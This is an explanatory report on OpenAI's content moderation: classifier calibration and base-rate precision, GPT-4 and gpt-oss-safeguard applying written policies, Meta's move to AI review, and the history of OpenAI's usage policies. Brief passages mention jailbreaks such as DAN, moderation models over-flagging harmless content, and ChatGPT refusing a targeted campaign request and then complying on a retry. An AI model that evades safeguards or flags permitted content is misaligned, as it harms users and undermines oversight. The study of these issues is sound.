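The new scores are also better calibrated, meaning they come closer to real probabilities. With perfect calibration, about 80 of every 100 texts that score 0.8 would break the rule. Better calibration helps developers choose a threshold, because they can estimate how many false positives it will produce.

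OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) gives this version's results on what appears to be the same public test set that Markov and colleagues used, again measured as the area under the precision-recall curve.

| Category | 2022 version | 2024 version |
|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 0.970 | 0.950 |
| Sexual content involving minors | 0.764 | 0.872 |
| Hateful content | 0.797 | 0.790 |
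| Hateful threats | 0.727 | 0.711 |
| Violence | 0.737 | 0.875 |
| Graphic violence | 0.606 | 0.822 |
| Self-harm | 0.807 | 0.841 |
| Harassment | 0.619 | 0.832 |

The newer, much larger model did far better on the categories that were weakest in 2022, but surprisingly, it was no better at detecting hateful content. One possible reason is that people disagree about what is hateful, so the labels limit how well any model can do.

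In June 2026 OpenAI let developers request moderation scores along with a model's reply, for both the prompt and the reply. The scores don't stop the model from answering, which a developer objected to in the forum thread *New feature*. They also arrive only after the whole reply is ready, so an app that displays text as the model writes it will already have shown the user everything.

### Why most flags can be wrong

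Even a good classifier can produce mostly false positives when violations are rare. In an example with invented numbers, one message in 10,000 breaks a rule, and the classifier catches 90% of violations but wrongly flags 0.1% of clean messages. A reviewer who handles 500 flags a day would see about 40 real violations, and the rest would be false positives.

| | 10 million messages a day | 1 billion messages a day |
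|---|---|---|
| Violations | 1,000 | 100,000 |
| Violations flagged | 900 | 90,000 |
| Clean messages flagged | 9,999 | 999,900 |
| Precision | about 8% | about 8% |
| Reviewers needed | about 22 | about 2,180 |

About eleven out of twelve flags are wrong, even though the classifier makes a mistake on only one clean message in a thousand. There are simply so many clean messages that the rare mistakes outnumber the real violations. If *p* is the share of messages that break a rule, *r* is recall and *f* is the share of clean messages wrongly flagged, then

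$$\text{precision} = \frac{rp}{rp + f(1-p)}$$

This formula doesn't include the number of messages, so precision stays the same as traffic grows, but the amount of reviewing grows in proportion. If messages increased a hundredfold, a team of 22 that could just keep up would need about 2,160 more people. At 500 flags a day, a reviewer has less than a minute for each. At the 150 to 250 passages a day that Sama's workers described, a billion messages would require about 4,400 to 7,300 reviewers.

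Precision depends heavily on how common violations are. The invented rate of 1 in 10,000 is in the same range as the rate of hateful threats that Markov and colleagues measured. But 3.4% of their random texts contained some kind of violation, most often sexual content. At that rate, the same classifier would have a precision of about 97%, and reviewing every flag on a billion messages would take more than 63,000 people. Reviewers looking for rare and serious violations therefore spend most of their time on innocent messages, while common violations are far too numerous for people to read.

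Flagging fewer clean messages would reduce staffing the most. In the example, halving the share of clean messages that are flagged reduces the team from 2,180 reviewers to 1,180. Catching every violation would add about 20 reviewers and barely change precision.

OpenAI's newest classifier shows the same effect in practice. On November 16, 2026, OpenAI's *Changelog* announced a free tool that helps approved organisations decide which images to review first for child sexual abuse. OpenAI estimated it would flag 48% fewer images than its existing tool while finding about as many abusive ones, which would make each flag roughly twice as likely to be right. Reviewers at the AI media company fal confirmed 72% of the new tool's high-confidence flags, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026). At invideo AI, one flagged case in four led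 to a ban.

### Languages, dialects and missing context

Only about 5% of the 2022 training examples were in languages other than English. Markov and colleagues said they had not yet rigorously tested the classifier on such text because nearly all of OpenAI's traffic was in English. This was sensible at the time but became a problem once people worldwide were using ChatGPT.

OpenAI's main response was the 2024 version of its public tool. In a test of 40 languages, it did better than its predecessor in 98% of them and improved by 42% overall. The largest gains were in Telugu (6.4 times), Bengali (5.6 times) and Marathi (4.6 times). Since the measure can't go above 1, the old score for Telugu, a language with more than 80 million speakers, must have been below 0.16. For almost two years after ChatGPT's launch, the public tool could barely tell safe from unsafe in the test's Telugu examples,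 although the test set was deliberately hard and ChatGPT may have used something better internally.

There is much less evidence about dialects. OpenAI's published tests divide text by language, so they can't show whether the classifiers make more mistakes with African American English, for example, than with newspaper English, but there are reasons to suspect that they might. Markov and colleagues acknowledge that much of their data came from a US context, and that settling disagreements between labellers by majority vote can override minority views. Even after their corrections, the word "gay" could raise a text's hate score and the word "her" its sexual score. OpenAI's 2026 document repeats the general warning about bias, but its only measurement of the corrections is the one from 2022.

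In the EU report's section on accuracy and the "possible rate of error", OpenAI cited the 42% improvement and described how it supervises reviewers, but gave no error rate. The company publishes counts of some of its enforcement actions, but without an error rate, outsiders can't tell how many of the flags behind them were mistakes.

Missing context is the hardest of these problems to fix with more training data. The frame from the war film does show violence, and the novelist's letter does contain threats. Even a refusal can trigger a flag, because a reply explaining why the model won't help a user build a weapon still discusses weapons. In its guide, OpenAI warns developers about this and tells them to treat scores as signals, "not as an automatic blocking decision".

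Having a person review uncertain flags is reasonable for a small app, which gets few of them. A company handling a billion messages a day can't have people read everything its classifier is unsure about. In 2023, OpenAI began trying out larger models that could check text against a written policy.

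## Using GPT-4 to write and apply content rules

A classifier is trained on labelled examples rather than on the written rule, so changing the rule means new labels and more training. GPT-4 followed written instructions well enough that staff could instead put the policy and a message in the prompt and ask whether the message broke the policy.

OpenAI tried using GPT-4 to write and apply content rules before the model was public. According to GPT-4's system card, which covers the model's risks and safeguards, staff had GPT-4 sort test messages using a draft list of prohibited categories, and its mistakes showed them where the draft had gaps. GPT-4 also produced initial labels for training data, which people then reviewed. Lilian Weng, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told Semafor that GPT-3 had not been good enough to do this reliably.

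OpenAI published the full method on August 15, 2023, in *Using GPT‑4 for content moderation*, by Weng, Vik Goel and Andrea Vallone. They encouraged trust and safety teams at other companies to try it.

### How the method repairs a rule

Policy experts first write a rule, then choose a small number of example messages and label them. OpenAI calls these labeled examples the golden set. GPT-4 reads the rule and labels the same messages without seeing the experts' labels. Where the labels differ, the experts ask GPT-4 for its reasons, look for ambiguous wording and clarify the rule. They repeat the process with the revised rule until they are satisfied.

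Suppose the first draft of a rule is "Flag any message about tracking a person who has not agreed to it." The experts write four test messages.

| Message | Experts | GPT-4, first draft | GPT-4, second draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| How do I hide a GPS tag in my girlfriend's car? | Flag | Flag | Flag |
| How do I find the GPS tag my ex hid in my car? | Allow | Flag | Allow |
| Where can I see the location of my six-year-old's watch? | Allow | Flag | Allow |
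| My husband shares his location with me. How do I open it? | Allow | Allow | Allow |

GPT-4's explanation is that the second message is about covert tracking and the third doesn't mention the child's agreement. Both are fair readings of the draft. The experts wanted to stop people from spying on others, but their rule also covered a victim asking for help. Their second draft reads: "Flag requests for help in tracking another person without their agreement. Allow parents to track their own children. Allow questions about finding or removing a tracker." GPT-4's judgments now match the experts' on all four messages.

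Then someone suggests a fifth message, from a father who wants to track his 17-year-old daughter's phone without telling her. The second draft of the rule allows this, but one of the experts thinks it shouldn't. GPT-4 could apply either version of the rule, but the experts have to choose one.

After several rounds, a small golden set may also leave the experts with a policy that fits those messages and little else. They need to check the policy on fresh examples, but OpenAI's description of the method doesn't include this step.

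Once the policy is ready, a company can have GPT-4 apply it directly. For large volumes of content, OpenAI suggested using GPT-4's labels to train a much smaller model. This model is a trained classifier like those used before, except that GPT-4 does most of the labelling that people used to do.

OpenAI claimed that all this cut the cycle of policy changes from months to hours. That is believable for the labelling and retraining, because human moderators can need months of training before they apply a change properly, as The Decoder's *Content moderation might undergo a rapid transformation with GPT-4* explains, while a model can use the new text at once. But OpenAI didn't back the claim with a dated example of a real policy. People also still have to write, evaluate and try out each new prompt, as *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT* (Neumann, Turk and colleagues,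 2026) points out, and that limits how fast a team can safely change its policies.

### How GPT-4 compared with human moderators

OpenAI published a chart comparing GPT-4's labels with those of well-trained and lightly trained human moderators. The Decoder reported that the well-trained moderators did better than GPT-4 in every area tested, though often by a small margin, and that the lightly trained moderators did about as well as GPT-4. Semafor reported that GPT-4 outperformed the lightly trained group.

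It matters that GPT-4 did about as well as lightly trained people, because companies don't have experts reading most of their flagged content. Techdirt's *OpenAI Says GPT-4 Is Great For Content Moderation* quotes Dave Willner, who had recently left as OpenAI's head of trust and safety, making this comparison. "Is it more accurate than me? Probably not," he said, but he considered it competitive with the median working moderator in at least some categories. Alex Stamos, then director of the Stanford Internet Observatory, said his students had tested GPT-4 against other tools, including Google's Perspective, and that it often performed best. They complained that it returned paragraphs of text when they wanted a score.

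OpenAI admitted that GPT-4's judgements could carry biases from its training and that people would have to monitor and correct the results. It wanted human moderators to focus on difficult cases, which also help most in improving a policy.

### Objections to the method

Techdirt doubted that GPT-4 could accurately explain its own decisions. A language model asked why it flagged a message will write a plausible answer, which may have little to do with what produced the flag. Even a wrong explanation can help experts revise a rule if it points them to an ambiguous phrase, because they can rewrite the phrase and check whether the labels improve. Accuracy matters much more when a company passes the explanation on to a user whose post it has removed. EU law requires platforms to give reasons for most such decisions.

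Techdirt's other main worry was consistency, since a language model can give different answers to the same question. OpenAI had claimed that a single model would apply a policy more consistently than many moderators who interpret it differently. Developers can remove most of the randomness with a setting, but small changes to the policy's wording can still change the model's answers.

In *Policy-as-Prompt*, Palla, Redondo García and colleagues (2025) tested the same policy written in several styles at Spotify, using 2,115 playlist requests and GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model. The model was most accurate when the policy had headings and bullet points, and least accurate when it was wordy. It scored about 79% with both a shortened version and one with altered punctuation, but it decided some requests differently under the two. Whether a request was allowed could therefore depend on the policy's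 punctuation, and a team that checked only overall accuracy would not notice.

The bias that OpenAI admitted to can skew labels in several directions. Help Net Security's *Google study finds LLMs are embedded at every stage of abuse detection* (2026) describes a survey in which Google's researchers found that different models bring different political leanings to their labels. Models trained on human feedback also tend to be overcautious and flag too much. Defenders of the method reply that people are biased too. Semafor gave the example of YouTube, where some moderators had flagged openly gay creators as "sexual" content. Human labels shouldn't be treated as neutral either, but some prejudices cancel out across a thousand moderators, while a single model applies the same ones to every message.

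Willner answered some of these objections in a talk at Harvard in March 2024. He recommended training smaller models specifically for moderation and including the policy in the prompt for every decision, so that the model only has to read the rules and classify the content. He also warned that errors and biases were inevitable and that language models were no panacea, according to Tech Policy Press' *Transcript*.

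None of this helps with the father and his 17-year-old daughter. Neumann and colleagues argue that moderation has always involved more than applying written rules, because moderators also discuss borderline cases, hear appeals and adjust as a community's norms change. Palla and colleagues worry that companies will start to prefer rules that a model handles well, even when a vaguer rule would be fairer. They suggest recording every change to a prompt and the reason for it. This would at least show whether a team had changed a rule because it was wrong or because the model kept misapplying it.

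### Models built to read a policy

OpenAI later built models specifically for this job. On October 29, 2025, it released gpt-oss-safeguard, two open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. A developer supplies a policy and some content, and the model returns a decision and its reasoning. The policy can cover anything. *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) gives the example of a gaming forum that wants to find posts about cheating.

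The models are based on an internal tool called Safety Reasoner. OpenAI trained it by giving it policies and content to label and rewarding it when its answers matched those of human experts. When OpenAI launches a new product, it often starts with strict policies and loosens or otherwise changes them as it learns about the real risks. It doesn't have to retrain a classifier each time it changes a policy.

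Safety Reasoner is too slow and uses too much computing power to run on everything. A small classifier first picks out content on subjects such as biology and self-harm, and Safety Reasoner examines only that content. Even so, safety reasoning has used as much as 16% of total computing power in some launches. OpenAI conceded that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still beat gpt-oss-safeguard, so such classifiers remain in use where a company has the examples and the rule rarely changes.

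Writing the policy also remained difficult. OpenAI found that even experienced developers struggled to turn safety goals into precise rules, and in March 2026 it released ready-made policies for protecting teenagers, according to Blasting News' *OpenAI lancia strumenti open source per la sicurezza AI dei giovani* (2026).

### Accuracy and cost in 2026

The most useful independent comparison is *BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026), which tested moderation systems on 1,100 harmful prompts and 300 harmless ones. These are some of its results.

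| System | Harmful prompts detected | Harmless prompts flagged | Seconds per prompt | Cost of all 1,400 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B, a specialised safety model | 94.9% | 0.0% | 0.19 | $0.18 |
| gpt-oss-120b, a general OpenAI model | 93.5% | 0.3% | 0.72 | $0.09 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 89.0% | 0.0% | 0.51 | $0.11 |
| OpenAI's free Moderation API | 74.1% | 2.3% | 0.34 | Free |

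The smaller gpt-oss-safeguard model did much better than the Moderation API, but the comparison is a little unfair because the test included subjects, such as plagiarism and privacy, that the API has no category for. At the price in the table, checking a billion prompts would cost about $79,000. A company of OpenAI's size can afford that, but the test prompts were short, and real conversations can be very long, so checking them could cost more.

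The perfect score on harmless prompts came from a test of only 300, so the true rate of false alarms could still be as high as 1.3%, or about 13 million wrong flags in a billion harmless messages. The researchers also left out borderline cases, which are the ones people most need help with.

Ordinary social media posts are a harder test. In *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026) gave several models the written policy of the social network Bluesky and compared them with its existing moderation system. In a random sample of 1,000 posts, 2.7% broke the rules. Google's Gemini 3.5 found 67% of the violations, but 45% of its flags were wrong. Bluesky's own system found only 12%, but none of its flags were wrong. Gemini had the higher F1 score, which combines precision and recall, at 0.60 compared with 0.22. A network that cared mainly about not punishing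 innocent users might still reasonably prefer Bluesky's system.

More detailed rules helped, roughly halving the share of posts that models flagged. Shieldstral, a safety model trained to accept any policy, did worse than the general model it was based on, flagging 34% of the random posts compared with about 10%. The study didn't include gpt-oss-safeguard, which handles only text.

Two models could also apply the same rule differently. One labelled a crude insult involving Christ as intolerance, and another labelled it as rudeness. When two of the researchers judged such disagreements, they often disagreed with each other, so a better model wouldn't necessarily resolve them.

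Cost is a serious obstacle to using the largest models. Running Gemini on the study's 4,000 posts, many with images, cost up to $49, or about 1.2 cents each. At that rate, a billion posts would cost around $12 million, so companies still use cheap classifiers to choose which posts to send to the expensive model.

### Replacing human moderators

OpenAI presented its method partly as a way to spare people from reading disturbing material all day. The experience of Sama's labellers in Kenya had shown how badly that work can affect people. The Decoder pointed out that the people who do this work might lose their jobs instead. Those who stay would spend more of their time on the hardest cases.

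In 2025, Meta moved about half of its human review requests to language models, and it planned to move more than 90% for some kinds of content by the end of 2026, according to The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast*, which cites the Financial Times. Meta says its models make 13% fewer mistakes than human reviewers and find 10% more violations.

Meta's employees gave the Guardian a quite different account, Harrison Dupré (2026) reports in *Meta’s Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*. They called the change "a mess" and said the models removed harmless posts and misunderstood context, especially in languages other than English. Both accounts could be true, because an average improvement can hide much worse results in some languages. Meta's figures also come from internal tests whose details it hasn't published.

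Meta says people will still write its policies and make the most difficult decisions, including final decisions on appeals over disabled accounts. But employees say users now find it much harder to reach someone who can reverse a mistake. Repro Uncensored, a group that monitors online censorship, collected reports of 296 appeals in the first half of 2026 and could document a reply to only 98, according to Infobae's *Empleados de Meta advierten que la IA borra publicaciones por error* (2026). The group's cases are not a random sample, and nobody knows how many of the replies came from a person.

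Neumann and colleagues would limit language models to assisting human decisions, because a model can't take responsibility for a wrong decision. At ChatGPT's size, people can't make every decision, but they can still answer appeals and decide whether to close a user's account.

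## The usage policies and the ban on political campaigning

OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) contains its rules for users and ends with a changelog that lists 14 revisions since February 2021. The early revisions concerned developers, who were building apps on GPT-3 well before ChatGPT existed. In the oldest entry, OpenAI clarified that it did not permit apps for generating tweets or Instagram posts.

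### From approving apps to monitoring them

At first OpenAI limited misuse largely by controlling who could use its models and what they could build. Developers had to join a waiting list for the API, which lets their programs use OpenAI's models, and get approval for each app before releasing it. OpenAI dropped the waiting list in November 2021, citing progress with its safeguards (OpenAI, 2021), but kept the approval requirement for almost another year.

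On October 25, 2022, OpenAI began letting developers launch an app as soon as they had submitted it for review, provided it followed the rules. To register, developers submitted a description of about two sentences and a screen recording of less than two minutes, ideally with a voiceover. They also had to send OpenAI an ID for each of their users, to help it trace abuse to one person instead of a whole app. On November 9, three weeks before ChatGPT's launch, OpenAI scrapped registration. From then on it looked for violations using both automated and manual methods.

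OpenAI said that monitoring would prevent misuse better and cause developers less friction, according to a developer who quoted its explanation in the forum thread *We no longer require you to register your applications with OpenAI*. The change clearly reduced friction, and OpenAI's staff no longer had to watch the videos either. The claim about misuse is plausible, because a two-minute video shows only what the developer wants to show and an app can change after it is approved, whereas monitoring shows how people actually use it.

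But with monitoring, OpenAI would usually learn about a harmful app only once people were using it, and it no longer had the developer's description to compare with the traffic. Some of the risk also moved to developers. In the thread *New Open AI App Review Process*, one of them called the October change "a sort of self-assessment", in which anyone who misread the rules could lose the money they had put into an app. The rules were easy to misread. Developers in the registration thread couldn't work out whether an app was allowed to ask users for their own API keys (the passwords that give a program access to OpenAI's models), which a reviewer would have had to tell them.

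Requiring approval could not have worked for ChatGPT, because its users have no app to register and the same person may ask for a recipe and later for a fundraising email. A user's purpose becomes clear only in the conversation, if at all, so OpenAI had to rely on refusals and monitoring.

On February 15, 2023, OpenAI merged its two sets of rules, one on what people could build and one on what text they could generate. The resulting *Usage policies* (2023) applied to everyone and listed 14 disallowed uses. A single list is easier for users to read and for reviewers to apply, but it did little for detection because some rules covered types of text and others covered activities. A reviewer can usually recognise hateful text by reading it. Political campaigning, which was also on the list, is harder to recognise because the same paragraph about a candidate's tax plan could come from a campaign,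 a newspaper or a school essay. OpenAI's public moderation classifier had no category for politics.

### A narrower ban on campaigning

The February list banned "political campaigning or lobbying" without further detail. OpenAI had barred political campaigns from using ChatGPT since its launch, according to The Washington Post's *AI could be used in the 2024 election from disinformation to ads* (2023). Kim Malfacini, who worked on product policy at OpenAI, told the newspaper that the company had seen politics as risky and had not wanted to "wade into those waters". Malfacini called that earlier policy "exceedingly broad".

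In March 2023 OpenAI narrowed the ban. Engadget's *ChatGPT is easily exploited for political messaging despite OpenAI's policies* reports that OpenAI introduced the ban that month, but the February text already contained a broader one. The March version prohibited generating campaign material in high volumes, aiming it at specific demographic groups, and building campaign chatbots. The official changelog omits this revision, skipping from February 2023 to January 2024.

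OpenAI apparently revised its rules partly because of press attention. The New York Times reported that OpenAI had made the revision after the newspaper contacted it. A user's post on OpenAI's forum, *Clarification regarding political/electoral use of GPT products*, quotes a Times article in which Malfacini said that campaigns could use the tools and that OpenAI was trying to prevent "scaled use".

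Malfacini gave the Post examples of what the rules allowed and prohibited. A candidate could use ChatGPT to revise a draft stump speech, but a campaign could not use it to write 100,000 different messages for 100,000 voters. The rules banned chatbots that spoke as a candidate but let political groups build ones that encouraged people to vote.

These examples are clear because they are so far apart, but the forum user asked about a case in between. Most political fundraising emails in the United States come from firms that write for dozens of campaigns, and the user wanted to know whether such a firm could use GPT models if a single campaign could. The user also pointed out that OpenAI's separate policy on sharing and publication still disallowed publishing content related to political campaigns.

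OpenAI enforced the rule against at least one company that spring. FiscalNote, which sells data and software to lobbyists in Washington, announced in a press release that it would use ChatGPT to make the lobbying and advocacy industry more productive. Semafor's *OpenAI shut down DC company's pitch to apply ChatGPT to politics* reports that OpenAI objected, and FiscalNote replaced those lines with a note that ChatGPT could be used solely for "grassroots advocacy campaigns". FiscalNote said it had never intended to break the rules. OpenAI did not object to a FiscalNote product that used ChatGPT to coach grassroots groups on their email campaigns, including subject lines and the number of links.

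OpenAI also told Semafor that it was building a classifier to flag requests for large volumes of text that appeared related to elections or lobbying. But the rule also banned single messages aimed at a demographic group, which a classifier based on volume would not flag.

### The Washington Post's test

The Post's reporters tested this in 2023 by asking ChatGPT to write a message encouraging suburban women in their 40s to vote for Trump, and to make a case for Biden to a city dweller in their 20s. It did both almost instantly. The first message promised economic growth, jobs and a safe environment for the reader's family. The second listed ten of Biden's policies that might appeal to young people, including student loan relief.

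In June, Malfacini confirmed to the Post that the messages broke OpenAI's rules and said the company was exploring tools to detect this kind of use. ChatGPT was still writing such messages when the Post published its report in late August.

Malfacini said the rules were difficult to enforce because they were "nuanced". OpenAI didn't want its technical measures to accidentally block permitted material, such as a disease prevention campaign or a small business's marketing. A health department may well want twenty versions of a message about vaccines, each for a different age group, and a detector that looked only for bulk or targeting would flag them.

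The explanation fits the Post's own prompts much less well. Each named a candidate, a demographic group and the purpose of the message in one sentence, which no health department would do. OpenAI had announced earlier the same month that GPT-4 could apply a written policy to a piece of text, and these prompts would have been easy to classify. A filter for them would still have caught some students and satirists, and campaigns could have evaded it by rewording their requests. Those problems would explain patchy enforcement, but the Post found that OpenAI had not enforced the ban for months.

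Other violations are much harder to detect. A user might ask for five reasons why young renters should like a housing plan and paste the answer into an advertisement. One conversation also can't show whether a message will go to one voter or 100,000. Outsiders have trouble spotting these messages too. The security expert Bruce Schneier told The Washington Post that if an ad reaches a thousand people and nobody else, "we don't have any visibility into it".

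In testimony to Congress in May 2023, Sam Altman named "one-on-one interactive disinformation" as one of his greatest concerns. The Post's test is evidence about enforcement, not harm, because it involved no real campaign and didn't measure whether tailored messages change votes.

### The 2024 election and the Dean Phillips bot

OpenAI revised the policies again on January 10, 2024, and explained its approach to that year's elections in a blog post five days later. The Daily Beast's *OpenAI Is Banning Politicians From Using ChatGPT in Campaigns* reported that OpenAI would not let people build applications for campaigning or lobbying until it knew more about how persuasive its tools were. GigaLaw's *OpenAI Limits Tools for Political Campaigning, Candidate Impersonation* reported that OpenAI also banned chatbots that pose as candidates, other real people or local governments.

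Much of this was not new. Malfacini had already told the Post in 2023 that a chatbot representing a candidate was against the rules. But the wording on campaigning had changed. It now prohibited "engaging in political campaigning or lobbying" and gave targeted material only as an example. Read literally, that was broader than the March 2023 version and might even have covered the candidate's stump speech.

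A test case came within days. The start-up Delphi had built Dean.Bot, which imitated Dean Phillips, a Democratic congressman running for president. It built the bot for a super PAC, a group that can raise unlimited money to support a candidate. OpenAI barred Delphi from its platform. The Verge's *OpenAI banned a political chatbot developer in its first election misinformation action* describes the ban as the company's first action of this kind. The super PAC reportedly planned to try again with an open-source model. Nathan Sanders, a data scientist affiliated with Harvard, had warned in the Post's 2023 report that no single company's policies could govern AI in elections, because campaigns could turn to open-source models.

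FiscalNote and Delphi had both made their plans public, so OpenAI could have found either case by reading the news. Ordinary users who broke the same rule in private conversations were much less likely to face consequences. In 2024, the Mozilla Foundation, which campaigns for an open internet, used a standard paid ChatGPT account to produce personalised campaign ads in about five minutes, according to its *Open Source Research & Investigations*.

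### The ban in the 2026 midterms

OpenAI now defines political campaigning in a separate help article, *Political Campaigning Restrictions*. The term covers creating or distributing "scaled campaign messaging" for or against a candidate, party or ballot measure. Campaigns may use ChatGPT for internal memos, budgets and data analysis, and for drafting a speech that a person will deliver. They may not use it for campaign emails, texts, social media posts or ads, or to decide which voter should get which message, even if a person checks each targeted message before it goes out. The 2023 rules let political groups run a chatbot that encouraged people to vote. The current rules ban public-facing campaign chatbots, which seems to rule out such a chatbot if a campaign runs it.

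OpenAI says these limits are meant to give the public and governments more time to adapt to AI. According to OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026), the company also refuses political advertising on its own platform. A separate rule bans election interference, including covert campaigns by foreign states.

The Post repeated its experiment before the 2026 midterms, with less one-sided results. Slashdot's *How US Campaigns Are Already Using AI to Try to Sway Voters* (2026) quotes the report at length. In late July and early August, ChatGPT wrote several fundraising texts aimed at mothers on behalf of a female veteran running for office. Around the start of September, it declined the same request, saying it couldn't target a demographic group such as mothers. It also wrote a fundraising email for a named candidate, then refused an identical prompt later the same day.

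The change over the summer may mean OpenAI had tightened its safeguards. But another answer flipped within a day, so a few attempts aren't enough to rule out chance. If chance plays a part, a campaign that gets a refusal might get an answer by asking again.

In financial disclosures, 39 candidates for Congress reported paying for an OpenAI subscription. The biggest spender, the New York Republican Mike Lawler, had paid about $3,260 since 2025, and his spokesman said the campaign would spend more on pizza for volunteers, according to Ekonomim's *Yapay zekâ seçim kampanyalarının içinde*. About 30 parties and political action committees had also paid OpenAI. The Republican National Committee had paid the most of these, roughly $9,700.

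Paying for ChatGPT does not break OpenAI's rules, which allow campaigns to use it for internal work. But two candidates said in their filings that they had used the subscription for advertising. Political consultants told the Post that the disclosures understate how many campaigns use AI to write to voters. One of them, the Republican strategist Eric Wilson, said that people mostly used AI for emails, ad copy and scripts, and didn't publicize it.

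Wilson also objected to the rules themselves. A campaign can use ChatGPT to develop its policy on early childhood education, he said, but can't use it to write a social media post promoting that policy. OpenAI would presumably answer that the danger lies in mass persuasion, not policy work. That distinction is coherent, but the current rules treat both a single post about nursery places and 100,000 personalised emails as violations, despite the difference in scale.

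### Age limits

Rules about age are similarly hard to enforce, because OpenAI can't see who is typing. At the end of March 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data, partly because ChatGPT had no way of checking that users met its own minimum age of 13. OpenAI blocked the service in Italy and restored it about four weeks later, after adding a screen where users confirmed that they were adults, or were at least 13 and had a parent's consent. A child could get past this screen by giving a false answer. Some later products had a higher minimum age. OpenAI's *Using ChatGPT agent in line with our policies* (2025) sets it at 18 for a tool that carries out tasks on websites. In January 2026 OpenAI began rolling out age prediction, in which a model estimates whether an account belongs to someone under 18 from signals such as the hours when the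 person is active. ChatGPT applies stricter settings to accounts judged to be under 18, and an adult the model misjudges can prove their age with a selfie or an identity document. This catches some children who lie about their age, but it also means asking some adults for more personal data.

### Circumventing safeguards and testing without permission

The January 2024 revision added guidance for particular services, but on October 29, 2025, OpenAI went back to a single set of rules for all its products. Its *Usage policies* (2025) prohibits "unsolicited safety testing" and "circumventing our safeguards", which covers jailbreaks such as DAN.

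The ban on circumventing safeguards wasn't new. WiredWhite's website has a copy of what appear to be OpenAI's general rules from 2024, which already included it. But those rules made exceptions for people OpenAI supported, such as members of its red teaming network, and for research that followed its publication policy. The 2025 text has no such exceptions. The older copy doesn't ban unsolicited testing, so that ban seems to be new.

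In 2023, OpenAI's Greg Brockman praised "democratized red teaming", but under the newer rules OpenAI treats uninvited testers the same as abusers. This makes enforcement simpler, because a user can no longer excuse a jailbreak by calling it research.

These rules make independent scrutiny harder. The policies don't define safety testing, and a study like Shen and colleagues' would seem to break both rules without OpenAI's agreement. The Post's 2026 test arguably would too. OpenAI may never enforce the rules against journalists or academics, but they have to rely on its restraint.

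### What changed in November 2026

The current policies took effect on November 20, 2026, a month after OpenAI announced them. OpenAI's *November 2026 Usage Policies update* (2026) describes several of the changes as clarifications, but comparing the old and new policies suggests that some of these changes go further.

| Subject | October 2025 | November 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Platforms that resell direct access to OpenAI's models | No rule | Need OpenAI's approval | New |
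| Law enforcement | Human review of automated high-stakes decisions | Also needs OpenAI's approval | New in the policies |
| Professional credentials | No specific rule | Nobody may claim or imply that the AI holds any | New |
| Automation in areas such as housing and credit | Human review of "high-stakes decisions" | Human review of actions, transactions and submissions too | Wider |
| Advice that requires a licence | No tailored advice without a professional's involvement | No tools that give others such advice without one | Narrower |
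| Training rival models | Not in the policies | A detailed ban | Mostly reworded from other terms |
| Children | A general ban on exploitation, with examples | More examples, including sextortion | Mostly reworded |
| Campaigning, circumvention and unsolicited testing | Banned | Banned in the same words | None |

The ban on training rival models dates back to at least March 14, 2023, when OpenAI published terms of use that barred customers from using its output to develop competing models. The ban now has its own section, which mainly spells out what counts, such as using an OpenAI model to grade another model's answers during training. It applies even to a contractor who does only the grading. The section also forbids attempts to extract "protected reasoning", the reasoning steps that OpenAI's models don't show users, by getting around safeguards or by other unauthorised means.

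The change from decisions to actions matters more than OpenAI's word "clarified" suggests. A rule about decisions covers a system that scores loan applications, but it might not cover an agent that files a benefits claim or moves money between accounts. Such an agent now needs human review if its action materially affects someone's rights, safety or access to essential services. The update is sensible now that OpenAI offers agents such as dots.

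The rule on licensed advice changed in the opposite direction. Under the 2025 wording, a user who asked ChatGPT about their own lease might have wondered whether they were breaking the rule. The 2026 wording concerns people who build or offer tools for others.

The new approval requirements partly reverse the decision of November 2022. Under the policies, most developers can still release an app built on OpenAI's models without a review, but a company that gives others direct access to the models must get approval first. OpenAI doesn't give a reason, but it is harder for it to identify and ban people who break the rules when they reach the models through another company.

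## The departure of the trust and safety head in July 2023

In a November 2023 article, The Atlantic called the trust and safety staff that enforced OpenAI's policies "already small".

A small team struggles to cover a service that runs day and night. Keeping one desk staffed at all times takes 168 hours a week, or a little over four people on 40-hour weeks. A team of twelve, for example, could staff fewer than three desks around the clock, with nobody left to write rules or advise engineers. Two weeks after ChatGPT's launch, Semafor's *Breakthrough AI tools still rely on old-school moderation techniques* (2022) reported that OpenAI used a mix of internal and external people to monitor content. But outside reviewers need someone to write their instructions and settle the cases they can't, so hiring more of them also adds work for the core team.

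### Fraud and a stretched team

After ChatGPT launched, OpenAI's executives disagreed about how many people to hire. The company then added hundreds, largely to expand its products, according to The Atlantic. The Pragmatic Engineer's *Inside OpenAI* (2023) reported that the Applied engineering team, which built ChatGPT, had 130 people by November 2023. The trust and safety team may also have grown by then, but it had started with far fewer people.

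Early in 2023, fraudsters opened OpenAI API accounts in bulk to collect the free credit that came with each new account. The Atlantic reported that OpenAI moved some trust and safety staff from work on other kinds of abuse to deal with the fraud.

The fraud was costing OpenAI money. Fake accounts also help people return after a ban, so making them harder to create helps enforce every other rule. But moving even a few people from a small team to fraud leaves noticeably fewer to deal with other abuse. OpenAI also had no automatic ban for repeat abusers, so staff had to do more by hand.

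Some employees struggled with their mental health under the strain. Others learned of a colleague's firing only when that person disappeared from Slack. The Atlantic was describing OpenAI more broadly here, so these details aren't specific to the trust and safety team.

### Why Willner left

Dave Willner had run the team since February 2022. He started his career at Facebook in 2008, helping users reset their passwords. He then joined its original team of moderators and wrote its first systematic content policies, according to Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *Dave Willner*. He left Facebook in 2013 and later built the community policy team at Airbnb. He began consulting for OpenAI in 2021 before becoming its first head of trust and safety.

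Willner announced on LinkedIn in July 2023 that he was stepping down. TheWrap's *OpenAI's Head of Trust and Safety Steps Down for Advisory Role* dates the announcement to Thursday, July 20, while Reuters' *OpenAI's head of trust and safety steps down* (2023) gives the day as Friday. Reuters published its story just before 4 a.m. New York time on Friday, about 1 a.m. in California, so he probably posted on Thursday evening.

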